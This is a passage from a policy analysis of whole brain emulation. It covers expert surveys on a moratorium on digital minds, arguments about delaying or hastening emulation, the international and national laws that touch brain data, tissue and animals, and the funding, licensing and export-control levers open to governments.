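Caviola and Saad asked participants whether an immediate moratorium on creating digital minds, lasting until 2040, would be good or bad. The scale ran from 1 (definitely bad) through 4 (unsure or indifferent) to 7 (definitely good), and 65 of the 67 participants answered. The median answer was 5, the mean was 5.1 and the most common answer was 6. Only eight participants thought a moratorium would be bad.

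This support is mild, and it was easy to give because Caviola and Saad told participants to set aside feasibility and enforcement. Someone who expected a moratorium to collapse within a year could still call it good. Most participants were probably also thinking of machine learning systems rather than emulations.

Supporters of a pause mainly wanted time to improve the science, build institutions and work out how to design happier digital minds. They thought people would lose little by waiting, because they could go on benefiting from AI that isn't conscious. Opponents replied that a pause would also hinder preparation, since regulators and the public could learn how to deal with digital minds from early experiments with a few of them, while the stakes are low.

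Some supporters also thought a moratorium on digital minds might require a broader slowdown in AI, which would give researchers more time to make AI safe. A ban on emulation alone wouldn't have this effect, because AI companies could carry on. Some opponents feared that a ban on digital minds would instead push developers towards less human-like systems that are harder to control.

Opponents also thought a temporary moratorium might become permanent, which would be a great loss if digital minds would have had good lives. Others pointed out that research might go underground or move to countries that hadn't joined, although that objection is about whether a ban would hold rather than whether it would be good.

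### Would waiting make emulation safer?

One argument against the moratorium is that delay could make things worse. If computing power keeps growing during a pause, the unused capacity (an "overhang") could allow digital minds to appear suddenly and in huge numbers once the pause ends.

Eckersley and Sandberg had already applied similar reasoning to emulation in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They concluded that, broadly speaking, it seems safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because processors would then be slower and its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs an entire data centre, there will be few emulations at first, and governments will have some years to respond. But if an ordinary office computer can run the first emulation, the computer's owner could start thousands of copies in a week.

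How much this counts against a ban depends on the bottleneck. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, as in most of Sandberg's main runs, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and a ban would lose that advantage. If biological data is the bottleneck, as Schons thinks, a hardware overhang is already building, and a ban would only enlarge it. Schons's view fits the current state of the field better, so the argument for hurrying is probably weaker than it was in 2014. It still has some force, because each year of delay makes copies cheaper.

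Eckersley and Sandberg add, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They also think the risk depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their processing power from thieves, emulation is comparatively safe, and publishing the methods openly makes it safer. If processing power is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might increase the danger. They tentatively favour open research. Someone more pessimistic about security could use the same analysis to argue for waiting until it improves, though a ban on emulation wouldn't itself make computers more secure.

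### Emulation and the dangers of other AI

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a finished human emulation but oppose research towards one. They argue that any practical route to a whole emulation passes through partial ones. Long before researchers could emulate a person, they would understand some of the brain's methods for learning and solving problems. AI developers could copy those methods and combine them with their own before anyone understood the parts of the brain that make people kind or trustworthy. Big scientific projects often stall, and one that stalled halfway to an emulation would have made AI more dangerous without delivering any benefit.

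If researchers use machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model, there is less reason to expect it to have human values. A team that can't measure how certain connections change might instead train the model until it performs well, but its performance would then depend partly on mechanisms that no human brain contains.

80,000 Hours raises a similar concern and cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 argument that "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows from the brain without copying it whole, is less safe than other kinds. One objection is that AI has so far taken little from neuroscience. People who make the argument accept this, but say this is because neuroscience hasn't yet found much worth taking. Even if they are right, the danger shrinks as AI advances by other means, because there is less for brain research to add.

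Another reply is that some brain research might make AI safer. The circuits behind human drives, such as loneliness or compassion, differ from those the cortex uses to learn. Mapping the drive circuits might help designers give AI humane motives, while understanding the learning circuits would mostly make AI more capable. On this view, governments should assess each project separately instead of slowing the whole field.

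This argument for delay also conflicts in practice with Metzinger's. He is worried about *running* a mind, so his ban would probably allow research on how neurons learn, as long as it created no conscious system. People worried about AI capabilities would restrict that research first. A treaty to satisfy both groups would have to cover far more of neuroscience than either is asking for.

Some safety researchers have wanted emulation sooner, mainly because they hope it could make AI safer. An emulation might inherit human motives, and people have long experience of understanding human minds, whereas the goals of other advanced AI systems may be unclear. 80,000 Hours makes both points but adds that human motives might not survive in such a strange environment, and that plenty of humans are selfish or cruel.

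80,000 Hours also expects emulation to be more predictable than other AI, because researchers will very likely emulate worms and other simple animals before people. But these early emulations would give much warning only if the last obstacle is hardware, not neuroscience.

Emulation might not remove the danger from other AI either. If emulations are less capable than other systems developers could build, somebody will probably build those too, and the world will face two dangerous transitions instead of one. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon accepts that emulation would not be a stable end state but suggests that it may still help people build safe AI. That makes emulation valuable mainly as a source of researchers, and only if it arrives before the AI they are meant to make safe. Forecasts that emulation will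 arrive early seem to rely on AI arriving first, so this is a weak reason to hurry unless governments also slow AI down.

### Cheap labour and entrenched power

One reason to worry about emulations is that they would be useful. Bradley and Saad (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that companies could easily copy them, mass-produce them and use them as cheap labour. An employer with an emulation of one good engineer could run ten thousand copies, and existing employment law wasn't written for such workers. Metzinger suggests that suffering could become profitable if systems that suffer learn faster. He also describes a more complex kind of suffering, in which a machine understands that its makers regard it as a commodity, and an emulated human would be well equipped to understand this.

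The political danger is that emulations don't age or die, so a dictator who continued as one, with a staff of loyal copies, might never have to hand over power. 80,000 Hours warns that digital people could lock in a society's values for a very long time and, in the worst case, make a totalitarian state permanent.

Governments could outlaw the abuses without restricting the research, for example by giving emulations legal protection, forbidding anyone to copy a person without consent, and limiting how many copies one owner may run. But these laws would need to exist before the first emulation did, and they might not be popular. Caviola and Saad asked participants to forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind, assuming it was a machine learning system. The median forecast was that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm and 30% would support civil rights.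 Participants also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could be harmed or benefited. A human emulation might attract more sympathy than a machine learning system, but companies that profited from its work would have the same reasons to resist these protections.

If laws will be late, delaying emulation looks attractive only if governments use the extra time. Metzinger's experience suggests they might not. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020. By his account, members removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from the final documents after a short discussion, mainly because industry lobbyists saw them as bad for marketing. Metzinger concludes that scientists can't count on political institutions to handle such problems and must first find a solution themselves. That is hard to reconcile with his main demand,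 a global ban, which only governments could enforce.

### Medicine, knowledge and survival

The usual argument for going ahead is medical. With a working model of a brain, researchers could try the same drug or operation hundreds of times, recording what every neuron did and resetting the model each time, which they can't do with a patient. Emulation would also be a demanding test of neuroscience, because a model built on a theory of memory could remember things only if the theory were right in detail.

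People who want delay can accept most of this. Much of the medical benefit would come from models smaller or less complete than a human-scale emulation, such as brain digital twins. A ban on running human-scale models would not affect this work, but a ban on scanning or on animal emulation would damage it. An accurate model of a mouse could spare many live mice from experiments, but if the model can suffer, the experiments would still cause suffering, in the model instead of in live mice.

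The hope of personal survival is harder to accommodate, because people who hope to live on as emulations need complete emulations of their own brains, and smaller models won't do. If emulation really would preserve people, then in every year of unnecessary delay, people would die who could have been preserved.

Brain preservation could reduce this loss. Someone whose brain had been preserved could wait out a moratorium if the preservation worked, somebody looked after the brain for decades, and the moratorium eventually ended. A permanent ban would therefore be far worse for these people than a long one. Even without preservation, a delay past 2050 might deprive few people of the chance to be emulated, because the first emulation will probably be generic and the median neuroscientist doesn't expect a personal one until around 2125. The whole argument also depends on an emulation being the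 same person as the original, which many people doubt.

### What the public thinks

The American public seems to favour restraint, at least in the abstract. The Sentience Institute, which studies moral attitudes to animals and AI, questioned about 3,500 adults in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, 69% said they would support "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs".

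This poll is decent evidence that Americans are uneasy about artificial minds in general, but weak evidence of how they would vote on a ban that covered medical research. Its wording mentions no costs, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. It also refers to robots and AI, with no mention of brain scans. Someone who would ban a sentient robot might make an exception for an emulation of a dying relative, or might find that idea even more disturbing.

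Americans don't regard the matter as remote, however. In another survey that Caviola and Saad cite, 838 members of the US public and 582 AI researchers estimated when AI might have subjective experience, and the median in both groups was a 50% chance by 2050. In Caviola and Saad's own survey, the median estimate was a 37.5% chance that the rights of digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics within ten years of the first digital mind. Politicians had shown much less interest. In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

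## What do existing laws and international agreements already restrict?

Four international texts address topics close to brain emulation: recommendations by UNESCO and the OECD, a Council of Europe treaty on biomedicine, and the European Union's AI Act. None prohibits building or running an emulation of a human brain. National laws govern parts of the work, mainly the handling of human tissue, experiments on live animals, and data about living people. The baseline should already include any small delay these rules cause, because forecasters made their predictions for a world with these rules.

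### The UNESCO and OECD recommendations

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. The recommendation is non-binding (UN News, 2025), although Smedley (2025) writes that it "entered into force" that month, which makes it sound like a treaty. UNESCO's constitution requires the 194 member states to submit recommendations to their own authorities and report on what they have done about them, but not to follow them.

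UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024) defines neurotechnology to include hardware and software that "directly access, monitor, analyze, predict or modulate the nervous system". Neither this definition nor the summary of the adopted text that the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO published in January 2026 mentions emulation. Governments negotiated the wording after the first draft, so the final definition may differ in detail, but both documents are mainly about devices that measure or alter a living person's nervous system.

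They cover some of the data that an emulation would need. According to the commissions' summary, neural data includes information about the structure of the nervous system as well as its activity, which would include a connectome, and governments should require explicit consent or some other legal basis before anyone collects or shares it. In the draft, UNESCO also wanted ethics boards to review private as well as public research, and wanted guidelines on consent for using neural data to train AI models, which is about as close as it came to addressing emulation. These measures protect the person who supplied the data but not a model built from it. Emulated animals are also outside the scope, because the draft "focuses on humans only".

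If anything, a government that followed UNESCO's guidance would probably bring emulation slightly closer. The adopted text encourages public investment, grants and tax incentives for medical neurotechnology. The draft also favoured secure repositories of brain data and fewer obstacles to sending that data across borders, both of which would help an emulation project.

Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, a law firm's summary, reports that under the framework, member states should prohibit enhancement uses that undermine human dignity or identity. A government opposed to personal emulation could cite that provision. According to the same summary, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act, so non-binding guidance does sometimes lead to law.

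In 2019 the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology*, which defines neurotechnology as devices and procedures used to "access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate, and/or emulate" the neural systems of natural persons. The word "emulate" doesn't appear again in the document, so it's hard to know whether the drafters had whole brains in mind. The shorter description in the OECD's *Responsible innovation* omits the word.

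Even if the nine principles cover emulation, they would restrict it little, because they are meant to promote health technology responsibly, through early safety checks, public debate and open science. The privacy principle protects data about "an identified or identifiable individual", which would include a scan of a named donor but probably not the pooled data behind a generic emulation.

OECD recommendations aren't legally binding either, but the OECD expects governments to do their utmost to follow them, and members that don't intend to follow one usually abstain. An OECD committee had to report on the implementation of this one within five years and must then report at least every ten, so the next required report could come as late as 2034.

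### The European texts that do bind

The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, came into force in December 1999. The Council's *Oviedo Convention and its Protocols* describes it as the only legally binding international instrument on human rights in biomedicine. About thirty states, all in Europe, have ratified it, but Germany and the United Kingdom never signed it.

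The convention does not mention emulation, but its rules on consent to research and on the reuse of tissue that doctors remove during treatment would affect the early stages of the work. Article 1 also obliges the parties to protect "the dignity and identity of all human beings", and a lawyer might argue that copying someone's mind violates their identity. That argument would be difficult to make if the person had agreed to the copying. To protect the emulation itself, a court would have to accept that it was a human being, a term the convention does not define.

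Article 18 of the Oviedo Convention prohibits creating human embryos for research, and a later protocol prohibits cloning human beings. No article of the convention prohibits creating a mind in a computer.

The EU AI Act of 2024 binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states, as well as foreign companies that sell AI there. Caviola and Saad found digital minds "conspicuously absent" from the Act, the Bletchley Declaration that governments agreed at a British AI summit in 2023, and the UN advisory body's report *Governing AI for Humanity*.

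An emulation might still be an "AI system" under the Act, which defines one broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. But the Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't apply to testing before a product reaches the market. A European laboratory could therefore build an emulation and run it for years without the Act applying. If a company then rented the emulation out to screen job applicants, the Act would give the company duties towards the applicants but not the emulation.

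The Act's extra rules for the most powerful general-purpose models would also fit emulations poorly. Regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ operations to *train* it. Most of an emulation's structure would come from a scan, so it might need little training even if running it took an entire data centre.

### Brain data, human tissue and laboratory animals

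Chile has gone furthest in protecting the brain by law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that legislation protect brain activity and information derived from it. The Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023, ordering the American company Emotiv to delete the brain recordings its headset had made of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the change. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and both define it as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system.

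A preserved brain has no activity, so a map of its structure seems to fall outside all three laws. The UNESCO and OECD texts do cover structure, but they aren't binding. Laws like Chile's would matter more for recordings of live human brains.

The rules on donated tissue are older and stricter. In England, the Human Tissue Act 2004 makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to store or use a dead person's brain for research without proper consent, which the donor can give while alive. Tissue banks also need a licence. In the United States, state laws on anatomical gifts let people leave their bodies to research. The federal rules on human-subjects research don't cover the dead, because they define a subject as a "living individual". None of these laws limits how finely a laboratory may slice a brain or what it may do with the images, so a project with willing donors would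 have to complete paperwork but would face no legal obstacle in principle.

Animal research law affects more of the route to a human emulation, because researchers will probably practise on animals first. The EU's 2010 directive protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. It covers vertebrate larvae once they can feed themselves, which zebrafish can do within days of hatching. Work on worms and fruit flies needs no authorisation under the directive. Before granting a project licence for experiments on living mice, regulators must weigh the harm against the expected benefit. However, killing an animal solely for its tissue doesn't count as an experiment, so mapping a mouse's brain may need less permission than recording its activity while the mouse is alive.

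American law has more gaps. The Animal Welfare Act excludes mice and rats bred for research. Laboratories with federal health funding must follow a policy that covers all vertebrates, but a privately funded laboratory might not be subject to either.

An emulated mouse isn't a live animal, so none of these laws would protect it. The EU directive could even encourage people to make one, because it requires researchers to use a method without live animals wherever a satisfactory one exists, and a reliable mouse emulation might qualify.

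### Denying personhood is not a ban

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. A legal person, such as a company, can own property, make contracts and go to court. Denying something that status does not restrict people from making it. For example, Idaho's law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, but farmers there can still breed cattle.

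These laws could increase or decrease demand for emulations. Employers would want emulations more if emulations had no right to wages or to refuse work, but people hoping to survive as emulations would want this less if they couldn't keep their own houses. Because developing emulation takes so much money, I suspect the employers' incentive matters more, in which case the laws would make earlier development slightly more likely.

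A court might not treat an emulation of a particular person as "artificial intelligence". But the person's family would have to make that argument, because the emulation couldn't bring the case itself.

### A moratorium on brain implants

The closest recent proposal to a ban on neurotechnology comes from Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*. They are worried about companies such as Neuralink and Synchron, which are testing implants on people with disabilities. Neuralink hopes eventually to sell them to everyone else. Bublitz and colleagues want governments to do the following:

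- develop a compulsory "Mental Impact Assessment", which would test under realistic conditions whether a device harms its users' thinking or emotions;
- keep implanted non-medical devices off the market until that test exists, regulators are ready and several ethical questions have answers;
- ban such devices for children.

The moratorium has no end date, and they expect the assessment alone to take years. They concede that moratoria have a "mixed track record" but think society would lose little by waiting, because they see no pressing need for these products. They also argue that governments might agree. The EU already regulates non-medical brain stimulation strictly, and China's 2024 ethics guidelines call for "moderation" in non-medical brain-computer interfaces.

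This moratorium would not stop a laboratory from scanning a dead, preserved brain. It applies to implants that companies place on the market, and the laboratory would be imaging slices of tissue with microscopes and selling nothing. The assessment covers harm to the mind of a living user, and a scan of a dead brain would have no such user. Bublitz and colleagues also designed the proposal not to restrict medical research.

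A ban on selling brain implants to healthy people might also slow emulation a little by reducing the supply of neural data. Synchron has said that its implants could allow "population-level neural data collection" for training AI, and recordings on that scale would help anyone trying to build a functional model of the brain. Patients with medical implants would still provide some data under a ban. Emulation requires reading from the brain, but Bublitz and colleagues know of no country with special rules for non-medical devices that only read from it.

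Their account of European law also suggests that a ban on emulation could restrict more than its drafters intend. When the EU put non-medical devices that stimulate the brain from outside the skull into its highest risk category, the rule also covered devices used in research, and neuroscientists objected fiercely.

### A donor in England and a computer in Utah

Suppose a woman in England agrees to donate her brain for research. After her death, a laboratory there preserves and scans it, then sends the data to a partner in Utah, which builds and runs a working emulation. This is far beyond what anyone can do today, but most of the relevant law already exists.

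| Step | Rules that apply | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the brain | The Human Tissue Act requires consent and usually a licence. Homicide law applies if the procedure starts before she is dead. | Nothing requires the consent form to mention emulation. |
| Slicing and scanning | The same Act covers the tissue, and the university or funder will probably want an ethics review. | The Act doesn't cover the images. |
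| Sending the scan abroad | The consent form and any contract between the laboratories may limit its use. | UK data protection law covers only living people. |
| Running the emulation | Utah's law denies it personhood. Ordinary property and computer law protects its owner. | No rule decides whether it may run, or under what conditions. |
| Copying or deleting it | Contracts and intellectual property law may restrict who can copy the files. | Nothing protects the emulation's own interests. |

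The law is strictest at the start of the process, where it protects the donor, but the donor's consent satisfies it. After that, whether her wishes are followed depends mostly on what she signed. If she signed a general form in 2030 to help dementia research, it may be unclear in 2045 whether she also agreed to be emulated. The OECD's principles say that people should be able to choose how others use their brain data and to have it deleted. Britain and the United States both belong to the OECD, but her family couldn't enforce those principles in court, and she would be dead and unable to change her mind.

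Moving the computer to France would make little legal difference. France has ratified the Oviedo Convention and applies the AI Act, but the convention has no rule about software, and the Act's research exemption would cover the project until someone tried to sell the result.

A judge might interpret an existing law broadly to protect an emulation that begged not to be switched off, and nobody can predict how such a case would go. But the case could arise only after the emulation was running, which would be too late to delay its arrival.

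### Has anyone made a plan since 2025?

Caviola and Saad stated in 2025 that no government or intergovernmental body had a plan for digital minds. The international texts that have advanced since then don't contradict this. In the January 2026 summary of UNESCO's recommendation, the commissions name medicine, consumer products, work and children as the areas for national action and don't mention artificial minds.

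The EU also ratified a treaty on AI and human rights in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty is meant to protect people from harmful uses of AI. It mostly doesn't cover research on systems that aren't yet available for use, and it has no provisions for AI systems that might themselves be harmed.

The American personhood laws are arguably the closest thing to a plan, since legislators in those states have decided in advance that no AI system will have legal rights. But they haven't decided what to do if one turns out to be conscious, so Caviola and Saad's statement still seems true, although some government ministry may have an unpublished plan.

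## Which steps could governments slow down or speed up?

Emulation can't happen until its slowest step is done, so a government can delay it only by slowing that step or by slowing another so much that it becomes the slowest. The slowest step now is collecting biological data, and public money pays for much of that work. Governments could block the later steps, scanning a whole human brain and running the model, more directly by law.

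### Public research money

Since 2014, the US BRAIN Initiative, a programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), has paid for many of the tools that an emulation project would use to record and map brains, although emulation is not its goal. Congress gives ten NIH institutes a base allocation for the Initiative each year, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 added a supplement on a schedule that was set in advance and ended in 2026. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* gives the figures up to 2025, and the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) gives those for 2026. The last row is a projection that keeps the base allocation at its 2026 level.

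| Fiscal year | Base ($ million) | Cures Act ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |
| 2027 (projection) | 234 | 0 | 234 |

The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell by 53% between 2023 and 2025, though nobody intended the cut to slow emulation. When the initiative's supplementary funding peaked in 2023, Congress cut its base allocation by $238 million, and didn't restore the money when the supplement shrank. The Senate tried to return the 2025 budget to its 2023 level, The Transmitter reported, but the House left the money out of its bill. In 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for the following year, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*.

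The 2027 budget is unsettled. A House committee bill would give NIH as a whole $47.3 billion, about $5 billion more than the president requested, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science bodies. But the bill contains no direct Cures Act money, as a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats notes. A stopgap law keeps federal spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), but it isn't clear that this makes up for the expired Cures Act supplement.

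The part of the NIH BRAIN Initiative closest to emulation is BRAIN CONNECTS, which develops ways to map the wiring of whole brains, known as connectomes. Its first round consists of 11 grants worth $150 million over five years, for researchers at more than 40 institutions, according to McGovern Institute's *BRAIN CONNECTS supports research projects aimed at mapping the brain’s connections* (2023). That is about $30 million a year, compared with the $100 million a year the initiative planned to spend on an atlas of the brain's cell types. The atlas would also help an emulation project, because cell types are a clue to how neurons behave, so a funding rule that mentioned only connectomes would miss some relevant work.

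A BRAIN CONNECTS centre at Harvard plans to image 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The whole brain is 50 times larger, according to the grant summary in NIH RePORTER's *BRAIN CONNECTS*. A second centre, at the Allen Institute, is building a pipeline for whole mouse brains. Its grant provided $5.6 million in 2024 and is listed in NIH RePORTER as running until August 2028. Schons reports that the programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033.

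NIH's goals for the human brain are more modest. Its call for human and primate centres asked for maps of the connections between brain regions, without the individual synapses, so even complete success would not produce the kind of human connectome an emulation needs. NIH also said that the results would inform its decision on a second five-year phase to map entire brains. That decision, presumably around 2028, is the most specific opportunity any government has in the next few years to speed up or slow down the scanning work. Sweetspot, a website that tracks US government funding, lists an NIH call for 3 to 6 further awards, with about $10 million in the first year and applications due in October 2027.

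### What the budget cuts did

The Trump administration has cut NIH funding mostly by delaying it. Congress rejected the administration's proposed 41% cut for 2026. But NIH committed its money about 44 days later than usual in fiscal 2025 and was still 42 days behind in early July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). One former NIH official said that an extra political review had blocked grants she had already signed.

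The White House budget office also wants NIH to pay for more multi-year grants in full upfront, so the same budget supports fewer new projects. Senator Tammy Baldwin, who opposes the policy, told a hearing that it had tied up an extra $2.5 billion in 2025 and left 22% fewer new research grants, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee*. The Scientist's opinion piece *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026) expects this change to outlast the other disruptions. When the BRAIN Initiative announced a new programme on brain circuits in August 2026, it gave teams of three to six investigators 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

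Nobody has measured how funding delays or the loss of researchers would affect the date of emulation. A grant that arrives six weeks late will hardly matter by 2050, but losing people could matter more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the field has no more than about 5,000 people worldwide, even counting neighbouring areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. A student who can't find a post in 2026 is unlikely to be running a laboratory in 2040.

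The cuts also suggest that reducing general science budgets is an unreliable way to delay emulation. When its budget shrank, the BRAIN Initiative listed BRAIN CONNECTS, its whole-brain mapping program, among the large projects it wanted to sustain. A government could cut neuroscience funding by a third and lose years of work on epilepsy and dementia while the mapping continued.

A narrower option is for governments to bar the use of public grants for scanning or emulating a brain at human scale. Several governments could adopt the same rule within a budget cycle, and medical research would lose almost nothing. But the rule would have little effect today, because no government is paying for a human emulation. It would start to matter in the 2040s, if a project needed tens of billions and had no private backer.

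### How much could private money replace?

The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that neuroscientists get about 60% of their funding from governments, although only 33 answered the question. For emulation, that share depends on the size of the brain being emulated.

A single large foundation could replace the $30 million a year that NIH committed to the first round of BRAIN CONNECTS. Private donors could also provide the $100 million that Schons wants for a fly or fish emulation, or fund a first mouse connectome, which he estimates would cost in the low hundreds of millions if software takes over most of the proofreading. Private organisations already do some of this work. Google Research built PATHFINDER, tracing software that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold, and the nonprofit E11 Bio is developing protein barcodes that give neurons distinct colours.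 Harvard, Google and Janelia, a privately endowed research campus, are producing one of the field's best datasets, which will combine activity and wiring from the same larval zebrafish and has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, published a plan for mapping a mouse brain. Wellcome estimated that imaging alone would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes running continuously, and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Human proofreading would cost far more than imaging, and Google and E11 Bio have since tried to reduce that cost. If their methods work at scale, private money could pay for a mouse connectome without government help.

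Schons estimates that a first human connectome would cost $100 billion at current prices, more than two years of the entire NIH budget. Philanthropists don't spend on that scale, so only governments and the largest technology companies could fund it. A company would need a commercial reason. Cheap digital labour might be one, but investors would have to believe in it before anyone had shown that it works.

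It is also unclear whether private money replaces public money or follows it. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, told the same Senate hearing, while discussing research facilities at smaller universities, that "once we invest, you get other foundations investing as well". If that holds for brain mapping, cutting public funding would cost the field more than the amount cut. Private laboratories also hire people who trained on public grants.

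Cuts to public neuroscience funding could also help emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues think that emulation may suit startups and "focused research organisations" (nonprofits with a single engineering goal and a fixed lifespan) better than university laboratories. Some of the scientists who spoke to The Transmitter expected falling public funding to push their colleagues towards industry. Cuts might therefore shrink neuroscience as a whole while moving some of its best engineers into organisations that could build an emulation, where grant conditions would no longer apply to them. This is speculative, but it is another reason to doubt that general cuts would delay emulation by much.

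### Joint funding and the Human Brain Project

International coordination could also make emulation arrive sooner. When one group shares a connectome, others can build on it at once. Scientists spent about five years digitising the wiring of the fruit fly brain, and in 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used it to model how the fly responds to sugar and grooms itself. If governments shared the cost of mapping mouse brains, agreed on data formats and paid for common equipment, they would remove obstacles that no laboratory can remove alone.

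Regulators trying to delay brain emulation might accidentally help researchers achieve it. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to test whether a model is a faithful emulation. Regulators would need such a test to define what a treaty prohibits, and researchers could then use it to measure their progress.

The closest thing to a trial of joint funding is the EU's Human Brain Project, which ran from October 2013 to September 2023. It cost about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million, and involved some 500 scientists. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a model of the human brain was possible within ten years, and simulation was central to the project's original plan. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and management and threatened a boycott. After mediation,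 the project changed its leadership and shifted to building shared tools for brain research.

The Human Brain Project ended without simulating a human brain. It produced a detailed atlas of brain regions, an online platform for data and models called EBRAINS, and computers with brain-inspired chips. Its researchers also developed personalised brain models that may help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, and a clinical trial in French hospitals has been testing them. These results are useful for medicine, but emulation still lacks the data it most needs, because an atlas of regions doesn't show how individual neurons connect or change.

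The Human Brain Project shows that a large joint budget doesn't automatically bring emulation closer, but it is weak evidence that joint funding can't do so. Its €607 million over ten years came to about €60 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the BRAIN Initiative received in 2023. Markram also wanted to simulate a brain before anyone had the data to build it from. A coalition that spent the same money on wiring and activity data from a few small animals, and moved on to mice only after those models worked, would be working on the step that is actually slow. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, and it could bring emulation forward by years if governments funded it well.

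### Consent and ethics approval

Ethics boards, tissue banks and legislators control access to human brains, and they could tighten the rules within a year or two. For example, they could require donor consent forms to mention emulation. This would probably rule out most of the brains already in storage, because people gave them for research on disease.

Requiring brain donors to consent specifically to emulation wouldn't delay determined researchers for long. They need only one whole human brain for a first scan, or a handful for a generic emulation, and people who hope to survive as emulations would volunteer. The rule is still worth having because it protects donors well. If ethics boards went further and refused all projects connected with emulation, they would have to decide what counts as connected, and brain banks that supply dementia research could lose donors who had read about uploading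 on the consent form.

Approval for recordings from living people affects a different step, building the functional model. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of patients with severe epilepsy, and researchers use the signals, with permission, to study speech and memory. Ethics boards could forbid the reuse of these recordings in large brain models. A ban would set emulation back only slightly as long as most data comes from animals, but it would soon harm people who need a speech prosthesis.

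### Licences for scanning, and control of equipment

A licence for human-scale scanning would be more precise. A law could require one for imaging more than a cubic centimetre of human brain tissue at the resolution of synapses. That threshold is 100 times the volume of the Harvard centre's mouse project, but less than a thousandth of a human brain. Laboratories could still study biopsies and brain-bank samples without a licence.

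Such a law would have no effect until somebody tried to scan a whole human brain, perhaps in the late 2030s or the 2040s, but it could then block the scan entirely. It would need to limit the total tissue scanned across projects, because otherwise fifty laboratories could each scan a small share and pool the data for a generic emulation. National health or science ministries would issue the licences, so the scan could still go ahead in any country without such a law.

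Governments could also restrict the supply of electron microscopes. Imaging a mouse brain takes 20 of them five years, according to Wellcome's figures. If a human brain takes about 1,000 times as much work, the ratio Schons uses for costs, it would need 20,000 microscopes for the same period. Only a few companies, mainly in the United States, Europe and Japan, make high-end electron microscopes, so a handful of governments could block exports on that scale. This would affect new orders within months, but not microscopes that laboratories already own. Chip makers and materials scientists use the same microscopes and would object to controls on anything smaller than a bulk order.

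Export controls on electron microscopes are becoming a less effective way to delay brain emulation, however. In expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in an absorbent polymer, and the tissue swells to as much as twenty times its original size. They can then trace neurons with light microscopes, which far more companies make and nearly every biology department owns. If expansion microscopy becomes the standard method, as Schons expects for mammals, the controls would mostly inconvenience researchers in other fields.

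### Data, computing and liability

Funders and journals usually expect scientists to publish their data, but they could make an exception for connectomes. The exception would cover new data immediately but couldn't withdraw data that is already public, such as the fly connectome. For small animals, it would seriously harm research by depriving outside researchers of data, including the Berkeley group and people who study movement or sleep and have no interest in emulation. For a human connectome, the exception might hardly be necessary. Wellcome expected the images of one mouse brain to take up about 500 petabytes, and images of a human brain, at a thousand times that size, would be too large for anyone to copy casually. A smaller file containing only the wiring would be easier to leak.

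Licences for large computing runs could slow the final step, running the emulation. They would not stop mouse emulations, since Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run a very simple mouse model, and any university can rent that many. The 20,000 needed for a human model are harder to get, and the countries that host large data centres could require operators to ask what a customer plans to run before renting out that many.

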